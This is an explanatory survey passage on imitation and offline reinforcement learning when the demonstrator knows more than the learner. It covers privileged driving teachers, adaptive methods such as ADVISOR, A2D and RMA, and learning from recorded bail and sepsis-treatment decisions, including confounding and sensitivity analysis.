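Tagor and colleagues knew the correct diagram because they had built the simulator. For a real robot, a designer would have to draw it from knowledge of the robot and its surroundings, and one missing arrow can change which observations the imitator should ignore. A designer who didn't know that wind deflects the compass would see no reason to leave out the compass reading.

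Even with the correct diagram, the Ant fails the exact criterion. Its hidden orientation affects both the expert's moves and where the robot ends up, so no set of inputs blocks every path. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this but say the remaining inputs are informative enough for the imitator to come close. The imitator's recent positions probably show roughly which way it is heading. The success in the mazes is therefore an experimental result that the imitability theorem doesn't guarantee.

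The criterion is also of little help with changes in the wind, because it concerns matching the expert in the conditions of the recordings. If the wind deflected the compass but had no other effect on the outcome, including the compass would open no path, so the criterion would allow it, but the clone could still fail when the wind changed. The compass did no visible harm in the mazes until the wind changed, so the change in the sensor probably explains most of the failures.

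The researchers also chose the misleading sensor and then changed the disturbance that made it misleading. An engineer who distrusted the compass could have removed it without a diagram. The comparison also may not fully isolate the effect of the compass, because the paper describes the causal imitators as receiving several recent steps and the others everything they can observe at the current step. The extra history could explain some of the difference, particularly in the large maze at 15% deflection.

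The limited time window suits gusts and tremors, whose effects are brief, but not a hidden goal that lasts for the whole run or drifts slowly. The imitator would then need a longer history to infer the hidden fact, as on the noisy bandit. But simply widening the window can hurt performance. In the large ant maze, most of the methods did markedly worse with 100 past steps than with ten or fewer.

Causal cloning needs only recordings, but Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn each trained for 2 million further steps in the simulator. A designer with a simulator could also make the compass unreliable during training by varying the wind. None of the eight methods compared did this, so the experiments don't show whether it would work as well as removing the compass.

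## Simulated driving teachers that see through obstacles

In a simulator, the designer controls both what the demonstrator knows and what the imitator senses. Researchers who train self-driving cars usually make the demonstrator as well informed as they can. It is fairly easy to make a program drive well when it reads the position and speed of every car and pedestrian from the simulator's internal state instead of relying on cameras. An imitator with cameras then learns to copy that program. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gave this two-stage method its name.

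### Learning to act before learning to see

Chen and colleagues used CARLA, the simulator from the copycat experiments. A hand-written autopilot drove for about four hours. One network, the privileged teacher, learned to copy it from a bird's-eye map showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. A second network, the student, then learned to copy the teacher, but it had only a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left".

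Chen and colleagues explain that two rounds of imitation work better than one because copying a driver from images combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act. The map shows the teacher where everything is, so it only has to learn to act. The researchers could also shift and rotate the map to put the teacher in awkward positions, such as facing the pavement, and train it to get back on the road.

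Once trained, the teacher is more useful than the recordings it learned from. It can label any situation the student gets into, so DAgger, which is a lot of work for a human expert, takes only computing time. It can also show the student where to drive under each possible command for every image.

The student was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA tests, although collisions and running red lights did not count as failures in those tests. It beat the previous record by 18 percentage points in dense traffic on a stricter test that counted serious collisions as failures.

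For some years, better experts produced better students. Then the students stopped improving while still performing well below their experts. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this was because of what the experts knew.

### Three mismatches

Suppose the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The student's images show a clear road and a car that brakes. This is the siren problem, which Nguyen and colleagues call visibility asymmetry.

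Even when the student can see another vehicle, it can't measure that vehicle's speed as precisely as the expert can, a difference called uncertainty asymmetry. Say an oncoming car is 60 metres away and the expert needs 3.5 seconds to turn across its path. If the car is doing 15 metres per second, it arrives after 4 seconds and the expert turns just in front of it. At 18 metres per second it arrives after 3.3 seconds, so the expert waits. The student may not be able to tell the two speeds apart, and will then sometimes turn in front of the faster car.

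Intent asymmetry is a difference in route information: the expert follows a detailed path, while the student receives a single target point some way ahead. If the point is in the next lane, it doesn't indicate when to change lanes, and the student tends to steer straight for it even when traffic is in the way. If the point is behind the car, as can happen on a roundabout, the student's planned path may fail completely.

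### Making the expert less informed

Nguyen and colleagues modified an existing rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, to reduce the visibility asymmetry. They hid from the expert any vehicles and pedestrians that the student's cameras could not show, allowing for their size, the weather and the time of day. The expert now stops for a traffic light only if the light is within the camera's view. Because the student seldom sees a speed limit sign, the expert drives no faster than the traffic around it, even where the limit is higher.

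To reduce the uncertainty asymmetry, they made the expert brake for visible hazards nearby, even when its exact measurements rule out a collision. The expert also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path. If it added ten metres to the front of the oncoming car in the example above, it would wait at either speed, and the student would no longer have to tell the two speeds apart.

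They then trained the same student network on each expert's driving, with the same amount of data from the same places. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. With the new expert, the student's score, averaged over three trained students, rose from 22.51 to 34.05 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres, the average rose from 83.56 to 84.94. The penalties for infractions multiply together, which is probably one reason the gain is so much larger on the long routes.

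By the same measure, the new expert drives no better than the old one. Both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive the new one scored 96.8 and the old one 97.0. But the new expert drove differently, finishing 96.6% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, up from 92.3%, and completing only 93% of the distance on the long routes, down from 100%. Some of the student's improvement may therefore come from copying a more cautious driver. The comparison also changed visibility and uncertainty together, so it doesn't show how much each mattered.

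The remedy for the intent asymmetry was to change the student. In the original network, the target point entered late, through a small component that let it outweigh the rest of the scene. Nguyen and colleagues removed this component and fed the point in earlier. They then gave the student three points (the previous, current and next) instead of one. Finally, they trained it on 73 hours of driving instead of 40 and added sensors, including radar. The driving scores show how much came after the change of expert:

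| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original student, old expert | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Original student, new expert | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Three route points | 42.13 | 89.29 |
| More data and sensors | 62 | 95.2 |

The final student still has an infraction on 13% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 3% for the expert. It does far worse on routes averaging 12 kilometres in a town missing from its training data, where it scored 3.5 and PDM-Lite scored 36.3. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to ordinary weaknesses of cloning, such as errors that build up and failure to get back on the route.

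### Why an informed expert never looks

Taking information away from an expert doesn't make it careful about what it can't see. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2020) describes a child who may run out from behind a parked truck. A fully informed expert slows down if there is a child and otherwise drives past at the speed limit. An expert with only the camera images would never slow down, unless someone had written a rule for parked trucks. The student should slow down at every such truck because there might be a child, but neither expert does this.

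Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, explain the problem in general terms. They define the imitation gap as the difference between the teacher's policy and the one a student learns by imitating it. If the student sees only an observation o of the full state s, the best imitation is an average:

π_student(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

The student averages the teacher's actions over all the states that look the same to it. This average can be a bad choice even if each action was good in its own state, and it includes only actions that the teacher takes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes a related risk for language models whose teacher has seen the answer.

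In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. Suppose the corridor extends ten squares each way and the agent can see one square ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is and reaches it in 10 steps. An agent without that knowledge should walk to one end and turn round if it sees that the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But if the student learns from the teacher's advice at positions where it can't tell which end the goal is at, that advice is "left" half the time and "right" the other half. The student therefore wanders at random until it can see one of the ends, and takes about 91 steps on average to reach the goal. The same thing happens to DAgger with the three doors.

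The imitator in the corridor eventually finds the goal, but in another example the imitator does worse. One of four doors has a combination lock and hides a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the other two each carry a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door is best and opens it. A student without that knowledge should enter the code and take the safe reward of 1, but the teacher never chooses that door, so a student who imitates the teacher opens an unlocked door at random and loses two thirds of a point on average.

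### Using reward where imitation fails

A common remedy is to train by imitation first and by reinforcement learning afterwards. With the four doors, this can be worse than skipping the imitation, because the student has to unlearn its habit and then hit on the right code by luck. Weihs and colleagues instead decide at each moment how much to rely on the teacher. Their method, ADVISOR, minimises

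w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−α d)

To find the distance d, they train an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, with the student's limited view, and measure how far its predictions are from the teacher's action. The constant α sets how quickly the weight falls. If the teacher always takes one definite action, and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability p, then d = −log p and the weight is simply

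w = p^α

With α = 4, a value chosen here for illustration, the weight on imitation is 0.96 on an open road, where the auxiliary policy predicts the teacher with probability 0.99. Next to the truck, if there is a child half the time, that probability is 0.5 and the weight falls to 0.06, so the student learns almost entirely from reward.

The formula works less well for rare dangers. If only one truck in ten hides a child, the auxiliary policy predicts "drive on" with probability 0.9. Each time the teacher drives on, the weight on copying it is 0.66, so the student still learns mainly to pass at full speed. A larger α would reduce this effect. Weihs and colleagues also consider distances that account for all the states that look the same to the student.

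On the doors task, ADVISOR earned the full safe reward of 1. Pure imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning scored 0, and the best of the ordinary mixtures scored slightly below 0. ADVISOR presumably used the rewards to learn which door to choose and imitated the teacher to learn the code, since the code never changes. In a realistic simulated home, it reached a given location in 88% of runs, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the robot had to find a type of object instead, ADVISOR was twice as successful as reinforcement learning after a tenth of the training, but reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead, at 32% to 30%.

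### Training the expert for its student

ADVISOR leaves the teacher unchanged. Warrington and colleagues change the teacher as well as the student, because they think the problem is that the teacher doesn't account for what the student can't see. They illustrate this with two small grid worlds, in which the agent loses 2 points for each step and 100 for hitting a hazard, and earns 20 for reaching the goal. In the first, the agent can cross a frozen lake that has a patch of weak ice or take a longer route around it. In the second, it has to reach the goal without meeting a tiger, and pressing a button along the way reveals which place is safe.

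| | Informed expert | Student that imitates it | Best possible without the hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger | 6 | −54 | 2 |

The expert knows where the weak patch in the ice is and always walks straight across, so the student does too, without knowing where the patch is. In the tiger problem, the student goes directly to one of the possible goals and never presses the button, because the expert doesn't need it.

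Their method, called adaptive asymmetric DAgger or A2D, repeats three steps. The student acts, at first with some help from the expert. The program then adjusts the expert, and the student learns to imitate the adjusted version. The adjustment makes the following quantity as large as possible:

the average of Q(b, a), with a drawn from E[π_expert(a | s) | b]

Here b is what the student can infer from its observations, and Q(b, a) is the total reward expected if the student takes action a and then continues with its own limited knowledge. The expert therefore gets no credit for an action that only an informed agent could follow up. Going straight to the goal earns the expert 6, but the same plan has an expected reward of −54 for the student, and going to the button first earns 2. Training therefore pushes the expert towards the button, even though it already knows where the tiger is, and the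 student can learn to search by copying it.

A2D was the only method tested that reliably found the best policy in both worlds. Warrington and colleagues also built the truck scenario in CARLA, with a child in half of the runs. Plain imitation trained quickly, but the resulting car often hit the child. A2D took longer to train and avoided the collisions.

The method requires a reward function and an expert that the program can adjust in small steps, such as a neural network. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the best driving experts are sets of hand-written rules, which can't be adjusted this way, and that practising in a large driving simulator takes a lot of computation. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) adds that neither A2D nor ADVISOR can use an expert immediately, because A2D first has to train the expert and ADVISOR first has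 to train its auxiliary policy.

### A robot that feels the ground

Sometimes the student can recover the expert's information without searching for it. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to walk on ground it could not see.

Kumar and colleagues first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train an expert that received 17 privileged numbers, including the friction of the ground, the weight of the load and the strength of each motor. One network compressed these into 8 numbers, and a second used those 8 numbers and the positions of the joints to decide how to move. A real robot can't measure friction directly, but if it slips, its legs don't move as commanded. The team therefore trained an adaptation module to estimate the 8 numbers from the robot's movements and commands over the last half second. At deployment, the expert's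 second network uses these estimates to decide how to move.

They trained the module on runs in which the robot walked using the module's own estimates, which were inaccurate at first. If the module had seen only the expert's smooth walking, it would not have learned to infer the ground's properties from a stumble. The same on-policy training also teaches an imitator to infer a hidden context on the noisy bandit.

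These are the success rates in simulation, under conditions slightly more varied than those in training:

| Controller | Success |
|---|---|
| Expert with the true values | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy trained for all conditions, without the privileged numbers | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical values themselves | 56.5% |
| Expert's walking network without the adaptation module | 52.1% |

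RMA closed about four fifths of the gap between the single policy trained for all conditions and the expert. Estimating the physical values directly worked much worse. Different combinations of load and motor strength, for example, can have the same effect on the legs, so the robot can't always tell them apart and doesn't need to. The 8 numbers encode only what matters for how it should walk.

A real 12-kilogram robot then walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing, although it had trained only in simulation. It crossed an oily sheet in 90% of attempts and went down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70%. Its failures included sudden drops on the steps. The robot can infer how slippery the ground is from its last half second of movement, but not where the next step ends. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reliable robot would also need a camera.

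The same method fails when the robot has to search. The adaptation module is trained to minimize squared error, so when the true value is uncertain, it outputs an average of the possible values. That is a reasonable guess for friction, but the average of three possible door positions may be a stretch of wall. Poddar and colleagues found that RMA never learned to explore in their tasks, because the expert's network had trained only on true values and uncertain estimates gave it unfamiliar inputs.

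Their method, described earlier, transferred from simulation to a real robot arm that had to find and pick up a cube with its cameras off. Over ten trials, its success rate was 40% higher than plain cloning's. In another task, a simulated arm with only a wrist camera had to find a peg and put it in a hole. Their student succeeded about 78% of the time, while Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 controlled the arm by writing short programs and succeeded about 50% of the time.

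### When to restrict, infer or reward

The simplest remedy, where possible, is to give the student the missing fact, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the extra route points. Otherwise, the choice of remedy depends mainly on whether the student can find out the fact in time and what it would have to do to get it.

Restricting the teacher makes sense when the student can't learn the fact before it has to act, and someone knows how a driver who doesn't know the fact should behave. Weihs and colleagues tested how closely the teacher's view has to match the student's, in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Students did almost as well as possible when their teacher could see exactly as far as they could, and much worse when it could see even slightly further. Designers can restrict a rule-based expert by editing it, but people can't choose to stop noticing things. A human demonstrator could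 instead steer through the robot's own cameras. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human drivers.

It is better to let the student infer the hidden fact when the student's ordinary behaviour soon reveals it and early mistakes do little harm, as with friction. Restricting the expert would then discard useful knowledge, and the student would learn to walk as cautiously on concrete as on ice. If the student has to search, Poddar and colleagues' method can teach it without reward to try one door after another, but not to press the tiger button.

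For behaviour that no informed expert would ever show, the student needs either a hand-written rule or a reward. Someone then has to define success, and the student needs a safe place to make mistakes. Privileged information can still help, because a program with access to the hidden state can evaluate the student's actions instead of choosing them. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains robots this way. During training, the network that estimates how good an action was receives the full state or data from extra sensors, while the policy receives only the inputs it will have later. Poddar and colleagues report that this method depends heavily on the variety of its training data when it can't collect its own.

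The parked truck case requires a reward or a rule. The camera image doesn't show whether a child is behind the truck, so the student can't infer this from its own driving until the child appears, and a restricted expert would drive past at full speed. A reward that penalises collisions heavily enough would teach the student to slow down, and so would a rule in the expert's code to slow down beside parked trucks. The rule is easier to implement, but someone has to anticipate the hazard to write it.

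## Learning from the recorded decisions of judges and doctors

The designer of a driving simulator can list everything the demonstrator knew, but nobody can do that for a judge or a doctor. Courts and hospitals have records of millions of decisions by trained people, but they keep them for legal and practical reasons rather than to train an imitator, so the records can leave out things the judge or doctor noticed. A court file lists the charge and past convictions but not how the defendant behaved in the courtroom. A hospital chart gives the blood pressure but may not mention that the patient looked grey and confused.

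Unlike most demonstrations, these records include how things turned out, so a program can try to do better than the people it learns from by finding out which decisions led to good outcomes. But the outcome is known only for the option the judge or doctor chose. A treated patient's chart doesn't show what would have happened without the treatment, and a program can't experiment on patients to find out, as an imitator can with the arms of a slot machine.

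### Four rules for the same patients

In a hypothetical example, a group of patients have identical records, but half of them look ill to anyone at the bedside. Treatment cuts deaths among those who look ill from 40% to 20%, but its side effects raise deaths among the others from 10% to 14%. The doctor treats only those who look ill.

| Rule | Who gets the treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The visibly ill | 15% |
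| Always treat | Everyone | 17% |
| Clone of the doctor | A random half | 21% |
| Learner that compares raw outcomes | Nobody | 25% |

The clone treats half the patients because the doctor did, but it lacks the information the doctor used to choose them. It does worse than treating every patient, which requires no extra information.

The last learner uses the outcomes and does worst. In the records, 20% of treated patients died, compared with 10% of untreated ones, so it estimates that the treatment doubles the risk of death. A similar error can occur with real patients who have sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the sickest patients may receive fluids earlier than others and still die more often, which can make early fluids look harmful.

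As with the siren, more records would not help either learner. The example fails the graphical test for imitation because the chart omits the patient's appearance.

### Whom to release before trial

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program to make this prediction, using records of about three quarters of a million people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

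The records show whether released defendants went on to commit a crime, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts and D = 1 release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a program trained on these records learns P(Y | X, D = 1), although the quantity needed is P(Y | X). The two differ if judges notice things that the file omits. Suppose two defendants have identical files and the judge jails the one who made threats in court. The training data include only the released defendant's behavior, so the program's prediction for defendants with that file will be too optimistic.

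Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using differences between judges. Cases reach New York judges more or less by chance, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and 18 of them commit a crime. The strict judge releases 80 out of 100, and 14 of them do. The program starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and jails the ten with the riskiest files. If seven of those ten are among the 18, the program releases 80 people, as the strict judge did, but 11 of them commit a crime instead of 14. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the program chooses only among people the lenient judge released.

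*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method, known as contraction, a heuristic, and gives the idea a firmer basis by treating the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, like the aircraft's earlier position in the wind example. A judge who released everybody would make this instrument perfect, because her cases would show how all kinds of defendants behave after release. In practice, even the most lenient judge jails some people, and the method can't show what they would have done if released.

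In one simulation, the program's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges may also have goals besides preventing crime in general, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

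The objection about unseen information is harder to answer. In the contraction example, the lenient judge's ten jailed defendants stay in jail, including any she jailed for reasons missing from the file. The comparison therefore shows that the program chose the *next* ten better than the strict judge did, but not that it could work without the lenient judge. To cut the jail population by two fifths, the program would have to release many people whom judges had jailed. Researchers have to estimate how those people would behave, and the estimate will be too favourable if the judges had good reasons for jailing them that nobody wrote down.

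However, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News.

Another way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that the kinds of cases many experts consistently reject would have turned out badly. This uses what the experts saw but also builds in any prejudice they share. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that missing outcomes remain a problem in current theory. If the judge knows more than the file contains, its analysis gives only a range for how accurate and fair a program could be. It gives exact answers only on the assumption that, among people with the same file, release was unrelated to the outcome, which amounts to assuming that the judge had no useful private information.

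### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to improve on doctors in a task that takes a series of decisions. Patients with sepsis need intravenous fluids and often vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and doctors disagree widely about how much of each to give.

The researchers used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions, divided into four-hour steps. For each step, they used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to assign the patient to one of 750 states, and they classified the treatment as one of 25 combinations of doses. They estimated how likely each treatment was to move a patient from one state to another. They then used reinforcement learning to find the treatments with the highest expected score, where a patient who survived 90 days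 scored +100 and one who died scored −100. On records of 79,073 admissions at other hospitals, the learned policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given.

Nobody had treated a patient by this policy, so the researchers had to estimate its value from what the doctors did. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives each patient's history the weight

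w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

Here π is the new policy and μ is the doctors' policy, estimated from the records. The method then averages the outcomes using these weights, so it gives the most weight to histories in which the doctors acted as the new policy would have.

This works if the state s contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. It fails in the example with identical records. To evaluate never treating, it gives treated patients a weight of zero and averages over the untreated ones, who were the healthier half. It therefore estimates 10% deaths, when the true figure is 25%. For always treating, it estimates 20%, when the true figure is 17%. A designer who relied on these estimates would choose never treating, which is the worst rule in the table.

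Something like this happened in the sepsis study, where Komorowski and colleagues had included, for comparison, a policy of giving no drugs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They argued that the evaluation favoured simple decisions about stable patients. It gave almost no weight to difficult cases in which the program and the doctors disagreed, while the doctors' own score included every patient who died despite good care.

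In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues said that the no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluated it only on patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They denied that this explained their own policy's score, since a program biased towards healthy, untreated patients would have recommended no drugs, and theirs recommended more vasopressor. This shows that the bias did not dominate, but some could still have been present. The same method scored both policies, and it gave the most weight to patients whose doctors had chosen to act as the policy recommended.

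The reply also reports that 22.47% of simulated patients died when treated as the doctors had treated real ones, compared with 22.5% of real patients. This check can't detect hidden information. In the invented example, a model that predicts death for 20% of treated patients and 10% of untreated ones correctly predicts 15% deaths overall when the doctor decides whom to treat, but its predictions for every other treatment rule are wrong.

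Preparing the data can remove the information a doctor acted on, even when her instruments recorded it. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses, then recovers within a few minutes of a vasopressor dose. The patient's average blood pressure over four hours may look normal, so in the data the program learns from, the doctor appears to give the drug to someone with normal blood pressure.

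When they built their own version, using 5,366 patients and one-hour steps, it would have left one patient untreated for hours while his blood pressure was dangerously low. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single case proves nothing. They added that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably because of some external factor. That guess is reasonable, but if it is right, the doctors knew something that no program trained on the chart could have learned.

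Sequences of decisions also make the evaluation less reliable. If a policy agrees with the doctors on 80% of decisions, it agrees with them on all of 18 decisions in a row for under 2% of patients. Gottesman and colleagues report that in a group of 3,855 patients with sepsis, the evaluation of one policy effectively rested on a few dozen. They conclude that learning from records is most trustworthy for small refinements of what doctors already do. Several of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote the paper, and in their reply they call the program a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready for use on patients.

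Later work has not solved this problem. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation of sepsis in which the researchers knew the true result of every policy. In that simulation, hidden variables made the usual evaluations too optimistic. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), newer programs that use deep neural networks may be more accurate than the AI Clinician, but nobody can measure this reliably because evaluations of them also depend on doctors' past choices.

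### How much would the doctor have to know?

A designer who can't rule out hidden information can use sensitivity analysis to ask how much of it would be needed to overturn her conclusion. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use this method to choose policies.

Take one of the two options, treatment or no treatment. Let ẽ be the probability that a patient received it, judging by the record alone. Let e be the same probability for someone who also knows how the patient would fare under that option. If the doctor used only the record, e and ẽ are equal. Kallus and Zhou assume that their odds differ by at most a factor Γ:

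1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] / [ẽ / (1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

When Γ = 1, nothing relevant is hidden, and larger values allow for more hidden information.

We can work this out for the invented example, where half the patients received treatment, so the odds from the record are 1. The treated patients who died make up 10% of all patients. If treating everyone would also have killed a share d from the untreated half, the odds of treatment among patients who die when treated are 10%/d. These odds can't exceed Γ, so d is at least 10%/Γ. The same reasoning limits the deaths without treatment:

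deaths if everyone is treated ≥ 10% × (1 + 1/Γ)

deaths if nobody is treated ≤ 5% × (1 + Γ)

At Γ = 1 these limits are the raw figures of 20% and 10%. At Γ = 2 both are 15%, and above that the treatment may be saving lives. The learner's conclusion that treatment kills therefore holds only if Γ is below 2. In the example, Γ is actually 4, because four out of five patients who would have died without treatment looked ill and were treated.

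The records don't show whether Γ is 1.5 or 4. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with this record, and a designer who assumes Γ = 1.5 considers stopping. By her calculation, stopping is guaranteed to prevent at least 4 deaths per hundred patients, but it will actually cause 8 additional deaths per hundred. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which aims for the tightest possible limits, also requires a correct assumption about hidden information, and that assumption has to come from somebody who knows the field.

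Kallus and Zhou's method starts from a baseline, such as the present standard of care, and departs from it only where the change is an improvement even in the worst case that Γ allows. They prove that, with enough data and a large enough Γ, the new policy will do no worse than the baseline. But the method can leave in place harm that the baseline already causes. In the example, with Γ = 4, it would change neither a baseline of treating everyone, under which 17% would die, nor a baseline of treating nobody, under which 25% would die.

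*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives exact formulas for the worst case and considers two aims. One is to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible, and the other is to make the worst possible improvement as large as possible. The choice of aim can matter a great deal. At Γ = 4, the death rate could be as high as 50% if everyone is treated and 25% if nobody is. A designer who considers only the worst outcome would therefore treat nobody, which is actually the worst rule.

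Uncertainty multiplies over a series of decisions. If hidden facts can change the odds by a factor of 2 at each of ten decisions, the weight on a patient's history can be wrong by a factor of up to 1,024, and the limits soon become too wide to use. Namkoong and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, get useful limits by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision in the series. They compared treatment with and without antibiotics in a sepsis simulation where the true factor was 5. Their limits could separate the two policies for assumed factors up to 5.6, while a simpler calculation could do so only up to 1.75. The assumption is plausible when a doctor makes one critical choice on first seeing the patient and follows the monitors afterwards, but less so if she returns to the bedside every hour.

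### Testing whether doctors use more than the record

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) look for direct evidence that experts use information from outside the record. They pair patients whose records are identical and swap the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors relied only on the record, plus some random variation, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the swapped decisions usually fit worse, the doctors were using information outside the record to tell the patients apart.

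They applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors could admit or send home. Admission counted as correct for patients who then needed urgent treatment, died or would have had to come back within 30 days, and sending the patient home counted as correct for everyone else. The record consisted of the nine facts used by the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. Swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records made the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only 2. The other swaps didn't affect accuracy, mostly because both patients had been admitted.

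The score nevertheless did at least as well as the doctors. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who needed it, and were right in 55% of cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have included 98% of the patients who needed it and been right in 60% of cases. People can therefore have useful private information and still decide less accurately than a formula, because they use what they know inconsistently. So the success of the bail program doesn't show that judges saw nothing useful in court.

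The test shows that the nine facts are not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing information can't be recorded. That information could include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out but a hospital's files may contain. The test also becomes impractical when a record has so many variables that no two patients match.

A more basic limitation is that the test works only if the decision does not affect the outcome. This was roughly true in the emergency rooms, because a specialist decided separately whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. In the invented example, the decision does affect the outcome. If the doctor had tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, 17% of the treated and 25% of the untreated would have died, and the test would have found a link between her decisions and the outcomes even though she had used no private information.

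### Leaving some cases to the human

If doctors know things that a program can't, the program can handle some cases and pass the others to them. Researchers call this deferral. In the invented example, sending every patient with the ambiguous record to the doctors reduces deaths from 17%, the best the program can do alone, to 15%.

Suppose there is a second group of the same size, whose records already show that they are ill, and treatment cuts their deaths from 40% to 20%. The doctor sees nothing in these patients that the records leave out, but she is in a hurry and treats only four out of five, so 24% die. The program treats them all, and 20% die. Across both groups, 19.5% of patients die if the doctor decides alone, 18.5% if the program decides alone, and 17.5% if the program defers to the doctor on the first group only.

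Finding the right groups is difficult. The records show how the doctor did in each group, but the program's result depends on outcomes that nobody observed, so comparing the two requires sensitivity bounds, an instrumental variable or an experiment. Counting how often people overrule a program is not enough either, because a judge may overrule it to jail fewer people in general. A fair comparison has to measure misconduct at the same number of releases.

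Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied where a doctor is needed alongside a sepsis program and how seeing its advice affects the doctor. On the records of 6,928 patients, the program's recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions. In patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, or with widely differing treatment options, the recommendations scored slightly worse than the doctors' decisions. This difference was within the margin of error, but the drop compared with other patients exceeded it. These scores come from weighted importance sampling, so hidden information may have distorted them too.

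The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 critical-care physicians. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment the panel considered optimal 47.1% of the time. When they saw the program's single recommendation, they chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. Some said the recommendation had made them think again about the patient.

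The improvement over physicians without advice could still be due to chance. Two other advice formats, which listed several options to consider or to avoid, brought no improvement. Physicians also moved towards the exact treatment the program recommended about as often when the recommendation was poor as when it was good. If advice has the same effect when doctors treat real patients, a doctor may give up a correct judgement based on information the program doesn't have. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, because the physicians worked from written cases without seeing a patient.

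### Recording more, and running trials

A simple remedy in the invented example is to add a "looks ill" box to the chart. A clone trained on the new charts would treat the right patients and lose 15%, the same as the doctor. The doctor would have to tick the box before she decides, because a box ticked afterwards might only restate her decision. Someone would also have to look at each patient to fill in the box when the program is in use.

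Kallus and Zhou compare insurance claims, which contain little about how ill a patient was, with electronic medical records, which include vital signs, history and response to treatment. The richer records make it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but Kallus and Zhou think this will never be completely true.

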